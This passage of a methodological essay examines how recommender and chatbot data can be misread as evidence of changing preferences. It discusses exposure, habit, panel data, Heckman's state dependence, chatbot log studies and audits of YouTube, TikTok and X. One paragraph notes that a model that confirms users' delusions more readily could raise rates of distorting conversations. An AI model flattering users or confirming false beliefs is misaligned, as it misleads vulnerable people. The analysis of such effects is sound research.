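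Since chance decided which films fell into which group, differences in taste can't explain these results. The recommendations seem to have worked largely by informing people. When users were unsure about a film, recommending it made them surer and moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. It also made them more likely to open the film's page, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%. Users reported their own viewing, because MovieLens doesn't stream films, and most of the 4,572 people the researchers invited did not take part. Still, the experiment shows that a recommender can more than double how often people choose something, and that a change in taste isn't needed to explain the increase.

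It can be hard to tell whether someone discovered a taste or acquired it. Suppose a woman who never watched westerns now watches one every week. If she gave the first one 5 stars, the recommender probably helped her discover a taste she already had. If her ratings of similar westerns rose from 2 to 5 over a year, her taste more likely changed. The westerns would have to be chosen at random for that comparison, because otherwise her ratings could rise because she or the recommender got better at picking good ones.

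Habit can also lead people to watch more without enjoying it more. Someone may open an app every night at eleven and watch whatever comes first. If that person gives the videos the same ratings as a year ago and still chooses the same things from a menu in another setting, the extra viewing reflects routine more than taste.

Satiation, or growing tired of something through repetition, works in the opposite direction. Suppose A goes from 50% to 80% of the feed and the user, tiring of it, now clicks on 9% of A items instead of 12%. If the user still clicks on 10% of B items, A's share of clicks rises from 55% to 78%, while its click rate per exposure falls by a quarter. The user seems to like A more by the first measure and less by the second, yet after a week without A may like it as much as before. Chaney and colleagues avoid the issue in their simulation by letting each user consume an item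 only once. Analysts of real data need to record how much of a topic people have seen recently, or measure again after a break.

### Clicking to steer the feed

All the corrections for exposure assume that a click reflects a person's interest in that item. But people who know that an algorithm is learning from them may click with future recommendations in mind. They might press "like" on a mediocre song because they want more from the same singer, or ignore a video they would enjoy because they don't want twenty more like it.

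In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, so the groups differed only in what the researchers told them. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, some participants read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest read neither message.

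People in the first group liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who read about listening time. If a real platform published a similar notice, the number of likes could rise suddenly without anyone enjoying the content more.

Participants may have done partly what they thought the researchers wanted. This objection applies less to a second comparison. Cen and colleagues told half the participants they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the music tastes of the general population. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes and skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They may have been training the algorithm, as the researchers believe, or they may have paid more attention because they stood to gain something.

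When asked about their own apps, around 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour to influence recommendations. That figure is rough because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the written answers in ten separate sessions, and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The answers themselves are more convincing. One participant disliked a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get similar bands, and others described using private browsing or separate accounts to keep certain interests out of their recommendations.

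Researchers can look for this behaviour by comparing clicks with private ratings that people know will not affect their feed. They can also ask people about it directly. The questionnaire in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) asks whether and how often people have interacted with an item on purpose to make it show up in their own recommendations. Such questions detect only deliberate steering, and people may also steer their recommendations without thinking.

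The table sets out how the explanations differ. Each row describes a pure case, and real changes may combine several of them.

| What changed | Private ratings of similar, randomly chosen items | Choices from a fixed menu with full descriptions | After a break from the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Change | Change | The change largely remains |
| Knowledge of the options | Stay the same | Stay the same, if the descriptions are good enough | The knowledge largely remains |
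| Habit | Stay the same | Stay the same, away from the usual setting | The habit may weaken |
| Satiation | Fall | Shift away from the topic | Interest recovers |
| Steering the feed | Stay the same | Stay the same, if the choice is private | Steering resumes when clicks affect the feed again |

No single column separates all five explanations. Private ratings distinguish a change in taste from learning, habit and steering, but ruling out satiation requires a second measurement after a break. Click logs alone provide none of these measurements.

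### Models that infer preference shifts from logs

Some machine-learning models are meant to detect "preference shifts" in records of past behaviour. They have the same circularity if they leave out what the system showed people. In the model by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), unobserved events such as a pregnancy change a user's preferences, which in turn produce the user's interactions. The model has no term for exposure, so if a store starts promoting toys and a customer buys more of them, the only possible explanation within the model is the customer's preferences.

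Wang and colleagues also leave out any effect of past interactions on preferences, which they consider relatively weak and hard to infer from interaction data. This may be sensible for their purpose of predicting what people will interact with next, but accurate predictions are poor evidence that a model has measured preferences correctly. In the earlier loop, a model that wrongly treated A's rise from 50% to 86% of clicks as a change in taste could predict the next round of clicks very well, because the feed would keep moving in the same direction.

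Carroll and colleagues' method is better in this respect because it uses a record of both the items on offer and the item each person chose. It estimates the preferences that would make those choices likely, then simulates how those preferences would develop under a different recommender. This requires assuming a choice model, a rule that links preferences to choices. In their model, the probability of choosing an item is proportional to its share of the selection multiplied by e^(β × value), where value is how much the person would get from the item and β is how consistently the person picks the higher-value option.

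The assumption matters because choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in value between the options. Suppose a feed offers A and B equally often and someone chooses A 73% of the time. A value gap of 1 with β = 1 explains this, but so does a gap of 0.5 with β = 2. If the figure later rises to 88%, the value gap may have doubled, or β may have doubled because the person now chooses more consistently. Both changes would produce the same log. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a known choice model is almost a necessity for their method.

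The researchers trained the model on 7,500 simulated users, each with ten rounds of choices, and it estimated preferences nearly as well as a method that was given the exact rules for how those preferences developed. Its estimates were also fairly accurate when the researchers gave it a somewhat wrong choice model. But they could check these estimates only because they had created the users and knew their true preferences. With real people, they could check only the predicted choices, and the same choices can fit quite different preferences, as the example with β shows.

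## Following the same people over time, and what chatbot logs leave out

Showing that people's preferences changed takes a panel, meaning data that follow the same identified people over time. A single measurement can't show change, however accurate it is. Comparing people only with their earlier selves removes the effect of turnover, because the same people appear on both sides of the comparison. It also removes the effect of lasting differences between people.

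Suppose a political enthusiast sees 50 political clips a week and scores 8 for how much she likes them, while a casual viewer sees 10 and scores 2. Comparing the two suggests that each extra weekly clip adds 0.15 points. A year later the service shows the casual viewer 30 clips a week, and he still scores 2. The extra clips had no apparent effect on him, so the gap between the two viewers may have existed before the service showed them any clips.

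More generally, person i's preference at time t can be written as:

y(i,t) = a(i) + m(t) + b × x(i,t) + e(i,t)

Here a(i) is the person's usual level, m(t) is whatever moves everyone at time t, x(i,t) is the person's exposure, b is the effect of exposure, and e(i,t) is everything else. Subtracting an earlier measurement from a later one gives:

change in y = change in m + b × change in x + change in e

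The usual level a(i) cancels out, so it no longer matters that enthusiasts have always seen more political clips. The changes in m and e remain, and an analyst can mistake either for an effect of the system.

### What a panel leaves in

Common shocks, which are events that affect everyone, are easy to see in chatbot logs. Anthropic (2026) reports in the June edition of its Economic Index that personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Some of the weekend shift may come from different people logging on, which a panel would correct for. But the same person also wants different things on a Friday and a Saturday, and a panel that measured them once on each day would record that as within-person change.

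The usual correction is to subtract the average change among people whose exposure stayed the same. This works only if the event would have affected both groups equally. An election probably excites enthusiasts more than casual viewers, and a feed also shows enthusiasts more election clips.

Regression to the mean appears when an analyst picks people because their first measurement was extreme. One month's viewing reflects a person's usual taste plus chance events, such as a week at home with flu. People with the highest figures have mostly had an unusually high month, so their next one tends to be closer to normal. If the average and spread stay the same and the two months have a linear relationship, the expected second figure is:

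average + r × (first figure − average)

where r is the correlation between the two months. Suppose partisan videos make up 20% of viewing on average and r is 0.7. People who watched 60% in January will then average 48% in February, and people who watched none will average 6%. A careless report could announce that the service had moderated its most partisan users and radicalised its least partisan ones. If the chance events in each month are independent, an analyst can avoid this by choosing people on their January figures and measuring the change from February to March.

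The timing of sign-ups can cause the same problem. Someone who opens a chatbot account during a divorce may write a lot about distress in the first week and much less six months later, whatever the chatbot did.

Changes in a person's life are harder to adjust for. A new father starts watching videos about babies, the feed shows him more of them, and his liking for them grows. The birth explains at least part of the rise in both his exposure and his preference. Comparing him with his earlier self doesn't remove the birth's effect, because he had no child then. Subtracting the change among people in general doesn't remove it either.

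A panel covers only the people who stay long enough to be measured twice. Suppose 100 people start with a score of 5 for how much they like a chatbot's flattery. Half come to like it more and reach 6, while the other half fall to 3 and quit. A panel of the remaining users shows a rise of 1 point, although the average among the original 100 fell by 0.5. Experiments can lose participants in the same way.

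### Stable differences that look like habit

Some claims about recommenders rest on the pattern that people who chose something before are more likely to choose it again. That pattern can appear even when past choices have no influence on later ones.

Suppose a service offers a choice between topics A and B every day. Half of its users always pick A with probability 0.9, and the other half always pick it with probability 0.1. Across all users, the chance of picking A is 50%. Among people who picked A today, the chance of picking it tomorrow is:

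(0.9² + 0.1²) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.82

Among those who picked B today, the chance of picking A next time is 18%. After two A choices in a row, the chance of another is 89%, and after three it is about 90%. The chance rises because each further A makes it more likely that the person belonged to the keen half from the start. Nobody changed, although on a graph this would look like a deepening habit.

Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, separates these stable differences from state dependence, a real effect of a person's past behaviour or exposure on that person's later behaviour. He pictures people drawing balls from urns, where a red ball means that an event happens:

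- With stable differences, each person's urn has its own fixed mix of colours. Past draws predict later ones because they reveal the mix.
- With state dependence, everyone starts with the same mix, but drawing a red ball adds more red balls. Past draws change later ones.
- With drifting circumstances, chance replaces some of the balls after every draw, whatever its colour. Past draws predict the near future better than the distant future, but they don't cause it.

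One way to account for stable differences between people is to give each person an intercept, a number for that person's usual tendency, when predicting current choices from past ones. In the example with A and B, a regression without these intercepts would estimate that picking A today raises the chance of picking it tomorrow by 64 percentage points. With them, the estimate approaches the true value of zero if the histories are long.

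Short histories also bias the estimate. With three days per person, the regression with intercepts gives an effect of −50 points when the true effect is zero. This is regression to the mean again, because an A on the middle day is often a rise from the day before and is often followed by a fall. With 31 days per person, the error shrinks to about −3 points.

Heckman estimated how much past work affected whether married American women worked later. For women aged 45 to 59, the estimated effect of recent work was 1.46 on his model's scale when he ignored unmeasured differences between the women and 0.14 when he allowed for them. Ignoring those differences overstated the effect about tenfold, even though the model already included each woman's past work. Adding past behaviour to a model is therefore a poor substitute for accounting for differences between people.

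### Testing the order of choices

Heckman's distinction suggests a test. If each person has a fixed probability of picking A, and each choice is independent of the last, then every ordering of the same choices is equally likely. For someone who picks A with probability 0.9, each ordering of two As and a B has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, whichever day the B falls on. The orderings remain equally likely in a group of people with different probabilities.

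The table compares the earlier population with two imaginary feeds. Each feed starts with one A clip and one B clip and plays one at random each day. One feed adds another A clip whenever it plays an A, but adds nothing when it plays a B. The other adds another clip of whichever kind it just played.

| Sequence | Fixed personal probabilities | Feed that adds only A clips | Feed that adds either kind |
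|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B | 4.5% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| A, B, A | 4.5% | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| B, A, A | 4.5% | 16.7% | 8.3% |

The test detects the feed that adds only A clips, but it misses the feed that adds either kind, even though every clip that feed plays affects what comes next. The second feed produces each sequence exactly as often as a population whose fixed probabilities of picking A are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Equal frequencies are therefore weak evidence that a system has no effect. An experimenter could tell the feed from the population by choosing the first few clips at random, since those clips would affect later viewing only in the feed.

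The test can also go wrong in the other direction. Heckman's data include 332 married women aged 30 to 44, of whom 49 worked in exactly two of the years 1968, 1969 and 1970. If each woman's probability of working had stayed the same from year to year, about 16 should have followed each of the three possible patterns. Instead, 24 worked in the first two years, 20 in the last two, and only 5 in the first and last. Differences this large would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times, so the order mattered.

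But when Heckman allowed for unmeasured circumstances that changed gradually over time, he found no clear effect of recent work on whether these younger women worked later. Such circumstances fit the pattern well because the demands of raising small children tend to last for several years. His conclusion assumes that earlier work did not affect these circumstances, which he could not test.

*A nonparametric test for path dependence in discrete panel data* (Kasy, 2011) generalizes the test. It allows today's choice to affect tomorrow's and checks whether earlier choices matter too. If they don't, two sequences should be equally likely when they start with the same choice and contain the same number of each kind of step. For example, A, B, A, A and A, A, B, A both start with A and contain one step from A to B, one from B to A and one from A to A.

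Kasy applied the test to 156,060 employment histories from 13 European countries, covering 1995 to 2001. Equal likelihood failed in every country, though only narrowly in the United Kingdom. The result depends partly on how an analyst defines the options. Grouping distinct options into one can make earlier history seem to matter when it doesn't. The same could happen if an analyst of video data put several topics under "politics".

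Kasy's test also assumes that each person's probabilities stay constant over time. He points out that no analyst can drop this assumption completely, because probabilities that drift freely could produce any set of sequences even if the past had no effect. A record of choices can therefore support a claim of state dependence only when combined with an assumption about how people's circumstances change, or with an experiment.

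Even convincing evidence that people's past clicks affect their later ones (state dependence) would not show that their tastes changed, because past clicks can also change what the feed shows them.

### Rated conversations with Claude

Studies of chatbots often lack the personal histories that these methods need. Sharma and colleagues found a rise in potentially distorting conversations among those that Claude's users rated, but the lack of such histories limits what anyone can conclude from it.

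The researchers used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. They sampled conversations from each month but did not link those from the same person, so the data can't show whether any individual's conversations changed.

Even the rise within topics could come from a change in who was rating. Suppose 5% of the people who rate conversations about relationships are in a crisis, and 60% of their conversations are potentially distorting, compared with 5% of everyone else's. The rate for the whole topic is then 7.8%. If people in a crisis come to make up 10% of raters, it rises to 10.5%, even though no one's conversations have changed.

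Signs of vulnerability among users also became more common. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether users had become more vulnerable, users had become more willing to disclose vulnerability, or the mix of people giving ratings had changed. They consider the first explanation unlikely because they see no reason why vulnerability in the population would follow a clear trend.

Linking conversations by person would only partly solve this problem. If the same raters showed more vulnerability in October than in January, a change in who gives ratings could not fully explain the increase. But someone who first mentions loneliness in October may have become lonely, or may have come to trust the chatbot enough to mention it. Telling which happened would require information from outside the conversations, such as repeated surveys about people's lives.

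Claude's own behaviour could have changed too. The researchers' classifier rates the chatbot's behaviour as well as the user's, and it counts a conversation as severe if Claude confirms a delusion. A new model that agreed more readily could therefore raise the figures even if users behaved as before.

The sharp increase around June 2025 came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues note that the rise continued over several months rather than happening all at once, which suggests that the releases alone can't explain it. That inference is reasonable but not decisive, because people may take months to discover what a new model will do for them. The increase in vulnerability among users is better evidence that something besides Claude's answers changed.

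Signs that a conversation had actually distorted someone's beliefs or actions, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted, also became more common in the summer of 2025, then less common at the end of the period. This rise and fall fits poorly with a steady, lasting change in users, although the researchers could detect such cases only when people described them in the same conversation.

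### Do experienced users get better at using Claude?

Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index comes closer to measuring change within people because it records how long ago each user signed up. It uses conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 to compare people who had joined at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude judged the longer-standing users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often.

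Longer-standing users might bring easier tasks, so Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as financial analysis of specific companies. The gap shrank to about 3 points. When Anthropic also accounted for the model, the type of use and the user's country, the gap was about 4 points.

Anthropic suggests that people may get better at using Claude with experience. It also gives two other explanations: early adopters may be more technical, and people who get poor results may leave. The task controls rule out simple versions of these explanations, but two people can differ in skill even when they ask for the same kind of financial analysis.

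Departures alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 30% of their conversations and the other half in 70%, for an average of 50%. After six months, 40% of the less successful half and 60% of the more successful half are still using Claude. The remaining users average 54%, 4 points above new users, although no one has learned anything. Anthropic says it has no data on people who signed up a year earlier and no longer use Claude.

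Success is different from preference, but the same problem affects the report's figures on what people use Claude for. People who signed up a year earlier devote 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. This gap could arise because people turn away from personal conversations as they gain experience, or because those who joined later had always been more interested in them.

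Data from a single week can't separate these explanations, because everyone with a year's experience also joined a year ago. Following the same people for another six months would let an analyst remove fixed differences between them, but it wouldn't isolate learning, because the models change while people gain experience. An analyst who allows for each person's usual level and for changes that affect everyone still can't distinguish a steady effect of experience from a steady improvement in the models.

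If users' learning slows with experience, it would be easier to detect, because newcomers would improve faster than veterans over the same months. Better models that helped everyone equally could not explain that difference.

Anthropic's June report shows that the company can connect different kinds of data by person. It linked survey answers from about 9,700 people to their use of Claude between mid-May and early June. People who handed over more of their tasks with little further input were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job prospects. Anthropic says it can't entirely rule out that this is because enthusiasts are more willing to delegate.

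The usage data cover only one short period, so they can't show whether delegation made people more optimistic or optimism led them to delegate. Surveying the same people again a year later would help, but the sample excludes anyone with fewer than five sessions, and only 12% of the people in it are women.

### Do ChatGPT updates narrow what people talk about?

The closest study to a panel of chatbot users is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* by Qiu, He and colleagues (2025). They suspect a feedback loop in which language models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to other people and then learn from the result, making ideas less diverse. They tested this with WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over about a year on a site that offered OpenAI's GPT models.

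A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, about 5.4 million in total. The researchers arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broad themes near the root. Their main measure of diversity is:

D = 1 − log(average of N/n) / log N

N is the size of the whole tree, and n is the size of the smallest branch that contains two randomly chosen concepts. If the two concepts are usually far apart, n is close to N and D is close to 1. If all the concepts are identical, D is 0. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

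Over the whole period, diversity on this measure fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo. The stronger evidence for a feedback loop comes from the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. Qiu and colleagues used a regression kink design, which tests whether a trend changes slope at a particular point. In its simplest form:

D(t) = D₀ + b × t + k × max(0, t)

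Here t is the number of weeks since the update, so the slope is b before it and b + k afterwards. If diversity was falling by 0.001 a week before the update and by 0.003 a week after it, k would be −0.002. Most other influences, such as the gradual spread of chatbots, should change smoothly, so a sudden bend suggests that something new began at that point.

On the main measure, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three updates the researchers could study. The results were less consistent for the later of the two GPT-3.5-turbo updates, where only two of six versions of the analysis showed a statistically significant fall.

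But an update can change who uses the site. Suppose 60% of messages are about politics and 40% are about religion, so two random messages have a 48% chance of being about different topics. After an update, people who write only about politics start to join, and within four months they write 20% of messages. Politics now makes up 68% of the total, and the chance that two messages are about different topics has fallen to 44%, even though none of the original users has changed. Because the newcomers arrive gradually, the trend in diversity bends downwards from the date of the update without a jump, which is the pattern the kink design is meant to detect.

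Existing users can also switch between models. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved some specialised tasks from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5-turbo, which could partly explain the opposite trends. But they doubt this explains the difference in moral, political and religious concepts.

Further regressions dealt with changes in who was using the site by covering only its most active 1% of users and controlling for user identity, time, language and other factors. These regressions tested whether a person's conversations became less diverse as the number of past updates increased. The estimated effect was negative in all six versions but statistically significant in only two. For the main measure, the p-value was 0.07. If updates had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 7% of the time.

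The six versions use overlapping data and related measures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between six independent results. One of the negative estimates was almost exactly zero. Each regression included only 181 to 272 people, fewer than two in every thousand users of the site.

The controls for identity are also weaker than they may appear. The researchers used a mixed model, which treats people's usual levels as random draws from a common distribution and normally assumes those levels are unrelated to the other variables. If people with narrower interests were more likely to keep using the site through several updates, some of that stable difference could be mistaken for an effect of the updates. Giving each person a fixed intercept would avoid this.

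Heavy users are also, by definition, people who kept using the chatbot. In a separate analysis, Qiu and colleagues found that diversity tended to fall with greater use among heavy users but rise among light users. They think the rise may partly reflect people leaving when they found the chatbot less useful, and partly new users discovering more things to do with it.

Even a firm result would only be about what people wrote to a chatbot, and that can narrow without any change in their values. Someone who first tries ChatGPT on everything from poetry to theology may later use it only for a weekly ethics essay and discuss religion with friends. An update that makes the model better at essays might also encourage this narrowing, without any feedback loop.

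Qiu and colleagues call their results early-stage evidence and say they don't know why diversity fell after updates. A further check would be whether conversations also became less diverse among people who used only GPT-4 when the site updated GPT-3.5-turbo. If they did, the update could hardly have caused the drop directly. The researchers recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots and outsiders could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

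## Telling the algorithm's push from the user's own choices

Panel data might show that someone watches extreme political videos on YouTube far more often than a year ago. Recommendations may have led that person to the videos, or the person may have gone to YouTube looking for them. The second case is self-selection into content, and it can look just like the first in viewing records.

Counting clicks on recommendations can overstate a recommender's effect. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who visits Amazon for winter gloves, sees a hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. A simple count attributes that click to the recommender, even if the shopper already wanted a hat and would have searched for one. Such counts had attributed roughly 10–30% of activity and revenue on websites to recommenders, but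 the paper argues that the true effect is probably smaller, possibly much smaller.

### Scripted accounts

Outside researchers can't switch off YouTube's recommendations for everyone, so many create fake accounts, or sock puppets, and record what the system recommends. The account first watches or likes chosen content so that the system can infer an interest. The account then follows a fixed rule, such as always playing the next recommended video, while software logs everything on the screen. Sock puppets also let researchers study recommendations without monitoring real users. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of whether YouTube steers children in Kyrgyzstan towards non-Indigenous content, used them to avoid large-scale surveillance of children.

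In the largest YouTube audit of this kind, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) had each of 100,000 accounts watch 100 videos from one of five political groups, for 30 seconds per video (*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*). The first recommendation on the home page then matched the account's group 58% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones.

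Each account next followed 20 "up next" recommendations in a row. For very-right accounts, the share of very-right videos among the recommendations rose by 37% over those steps, though those videos hardly became more extreme. Videos from channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of accounts were recommended at least one such video.

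These figures describe a user who always plays whatever comes next. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge this and that they had no data on anyone's attitudes. They reply that their audit shows what would happen if people followed the recommendations, and that over 70% of viewing on YouTube comes from recommendations. But that 70% includes viewing by people who look through 20 suggestions and pick the one they like, so the figure doesn't show that people follow recommendations blindly.

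### Newer audits of TikTok and X

The results of TikTok audits depend heavily on how the test accounts are scripted to behave. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), six accounts were scripted to show an interest in gaming, and gaming videos made up 53–66% of what they saw, while food videos made up less than 4%. But in a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts passively watched partisan election videos and their feeds did not become meaningfully partisan. An auditor who stopped at the pilot could have concluded that TikTok doesn't personalise political content.

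An audit's technical set-up also affects its results. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), bots watched each video for at most ten seconds, and only ten videos an hour, to avoid detection, but few people use TikTok like that. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) points out that earlier audits mostly used TikTok's website, which lacks key features of the app and which only a minority of users visit. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Pirwani Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) likewise found that auditors' choices of method affect the recommendations they get.

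An audit of X offers better evidence of a push that users didn't ask for. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 personas with fixed demographics and politics. The language model GPT-4o used these personas to run 1,120 accounts for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. Each account used both X's algorithmic feed, For You, and its Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in date order.

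Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed and about 18% of For You, a relative increase of 23%. The share of left-leaning posts did not clearly change. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed and were 39% more common in For You. The increase in right-leaning posts was almost the same for left-leaning accounts (22%) as for right-leaning ones (25%), so users' taste for such posts is unlikely to explain it.

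With real users, researchers often have to infer people's politics from clicks that the feed has already influenced. Morosini and colleagues avoided this by setting each persona's politics in advance. They argue that their accounts don't need to imitate people perfectly, as long as they behave consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalisation. That is a fair defence of the comparison between feeds, but they concede that GPT-4o's tendencies may have affected the size of the gaps. The prompt also encouraged accounts to like, follow or read replies at least once every five posts. And since For You includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, some of the difference may come from this wider pool rather than the ranking.

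All these audits measure exposure, and people ignore much of what a feed shows them. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) therefore separately measures the variety of news that a recommender shows and the variety that people consume.

### What real viewers watched

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded the desktop browsing of 1,181 American adults in the second half of 2020, including the recommendations beside each video. Of these, 851 had also answered survey questions about race and sexism in late 2018. The researchers used experts' lists to identify extremist channels and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative list is broad, and Joe Rogan's channel accounted for over a fifth of the time people spent on the channels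 in it.

Only 15% of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and 6% watched anything from an extremist one. Just 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of alternative views and 85% of extremist ones. Participants' hostile sexism in 2018 also predicted their viewing in 2020. In the study's model, people with the lowest score spent 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels and those with the highest spent 383 minutes, though the second figure must be based on very few people.

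The researchers also counted "rabbit holes", in which someone follows a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. This happened in 0.01% of video visits and to 3% of participants.

These results suggest that most of this viewing came from demand, but they don't show where the demand came from. Someone who discovered an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would look in 2020 like someone who had sought it out. Chen and colleagues note that YouTube may also have increased some people's resentment before the 2018 survey. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce the spread of borderline content, so the study may have missed the period when recommendations had the most influence. For these reasons, the researchers make no causal claims.

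Two other findings are weaker evidence of demand than they may seem. About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos followed a visit to another website, but so did 42% of views of mainstream news. Attitudes were quite stable, with correlations between the 2018 and 2020 surveys of 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism, but the correlations would be just as high if everyone's scores had risen by the same amount.

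### Why audits and viewing records disagree

By 2022, audits had repeatedly found that following recommendations led to more extreme or conspiratorial videos, while records of real viewers suggested that recommendations were not the main route to them. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) describes a simulation in which both findings are true. It has 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The far-left and far-right videos appeal to a small group of users and very little to the rest. The recommender offers each user 20 videos at a time, chosen because similar users watched them.

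In the first version, users pick from the recommendations at random, much as audit bots do. Those who start with one far-right video see the far-right share of their recommendations rise from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. In the second version, users pick according to their tastes. Those who start with a centrist video rarely see or choose extreme videos. On average, users watch fewer extreme videos than they would if they chose from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

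The researchers compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that the two sets of findings can be compatible, but not that this is why they differ on YouTube. The model's results depend on how niche a topic is, so Japanese carpentry could follow the same pattern as extremism. The model also assumes that every user's tastes are fixed, which excludes the possibility that watching a few extreme videos makes someone want more.

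Part of the disagreement is about what "amplify" means. The X audit compared an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, while the simulation compared viewing with free choice from a catalogue. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared recommendations with people's own histories. Personalised recommenders suggested fewer items with content warnings than users had previously chosen, while lists of popular or random items did worse. The same recommender could therefore amplify a topic by one standard and reduce it by another.

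In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, Munger argues that public debate fixed on the recommendation algorithm too early. On an alternative supply-and-demand account, extreme videos thrive because some people want them and YouTube makes it easy for creators to reach those people and earn money from them. On that view, YouTube still bears some responsibility, but a better recommender would not solve much.

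### Replaying a real person's history

To separate the recommender's contribution from the viewer's, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two kinds of study. Their method has four steps:

1. Take 120 consecutive videos from a real person's viewing record.
2. Have four logged-in bots watch the first 60, so that YouTube has the same information about each.
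3. Let one bot, the control, continue with the person's next 60 videos. The other three choose only from recommendations, taking the top "up next" video, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the home page.
4. Subtract the average partisan score of each recommendation-only bot from the control's. The researchers call this gap the user's preference.

The viewing records came from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers selected 125 histories, 93 with heavy far-right viewing and 32 that were almost entirely centrist, and ran the bots in early 2023. The control watched more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations. On a scale where far-right videos score above 0.16, the estimated gap was 0.016 for the random sidebar choice, 0.029 for "up next" and 0.047 for the home page. The gap was small for centrist histories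 and grew with the amount of far-right viewing.

The researchers classified histories by the first 60 videos alone, so regression to the mean would shrink the gap and can't have created it.

In another test, bots replayed a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 of the centrist's videos, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. The sidebar, at least, adapts quickly when a viewer's choices change.

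Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing since 2019 mostly reflects people's own preferences and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it. The experiment does not fully support the first claim, because its control replays what a person actually watched while YouTube's recommendations were on the screen. It therefore compares a person using recommendations with recommendations that nobody is choosing from. No bot in the experiment shows what the person would have watched without recommendations.

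### What an 8-point gap would mean

Suppose 30% of the videos a woman watches are partisan, while a bot that continues from the same watch history by picking recommendations at random reaches 22%. The 8-point gap shows that her own choices led her to more partisan content than the recommendations alone would have over that period. This is good evidence that she was not just passively following the sidebar's recommendations.

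If 22% of a user's recommendations are partisan and she is 1.5 times as likely to click on those as on the others, partisan videos will make up about 30% of her clicks. The higher share doesn't show that she found the additional videos elsewhere, because she could have reached it without using the search box.

The gap also doesn't divide her viewing into 22 points from the algorithm and 8 from her, because the bot's recommendations depend on the history it replayed, which she helped create. That history may itself reflect years of earlier recommendations. The table compares two viewers with identical records.

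| | Viewer who arrived with the taste | Viewer who acquired it from recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan viewing if there had never been recommendations | 30% | 10% |
| Partisan viewing now | 30% | 30% |
| Bot continuing the same history | 22% | 22% |
| Gap between viewer and bot | 8 points | 8 points |
| Effect of past recommendations on viewing | None | 20 points |

The bot experiment produces the same result for both people, although recommendations tripled the second person's partisan viewing. Calling the gap "preference" is accurate only if the word means what someone wants now, regardless of how they came to want it. In a simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), continued use of recommendations steadily narrowed what each user consumed under every recommender tested. This gives some reason to take the second case seriously, because a long history may well reflect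 the system's influence.

Bots also have no preferences to change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that the gap was larger when people had just watched several far-right videos close together, and they interpret such bursts as a sign that the person's preferences had shifted. But the videos themselves may have caused that shift. If they persuaded the viewer to seek out more, the control bot would replay those later choices, while the other bots would watch the same videos without being persuaded. The method would then count persuasion by the videos as the user's own choice.

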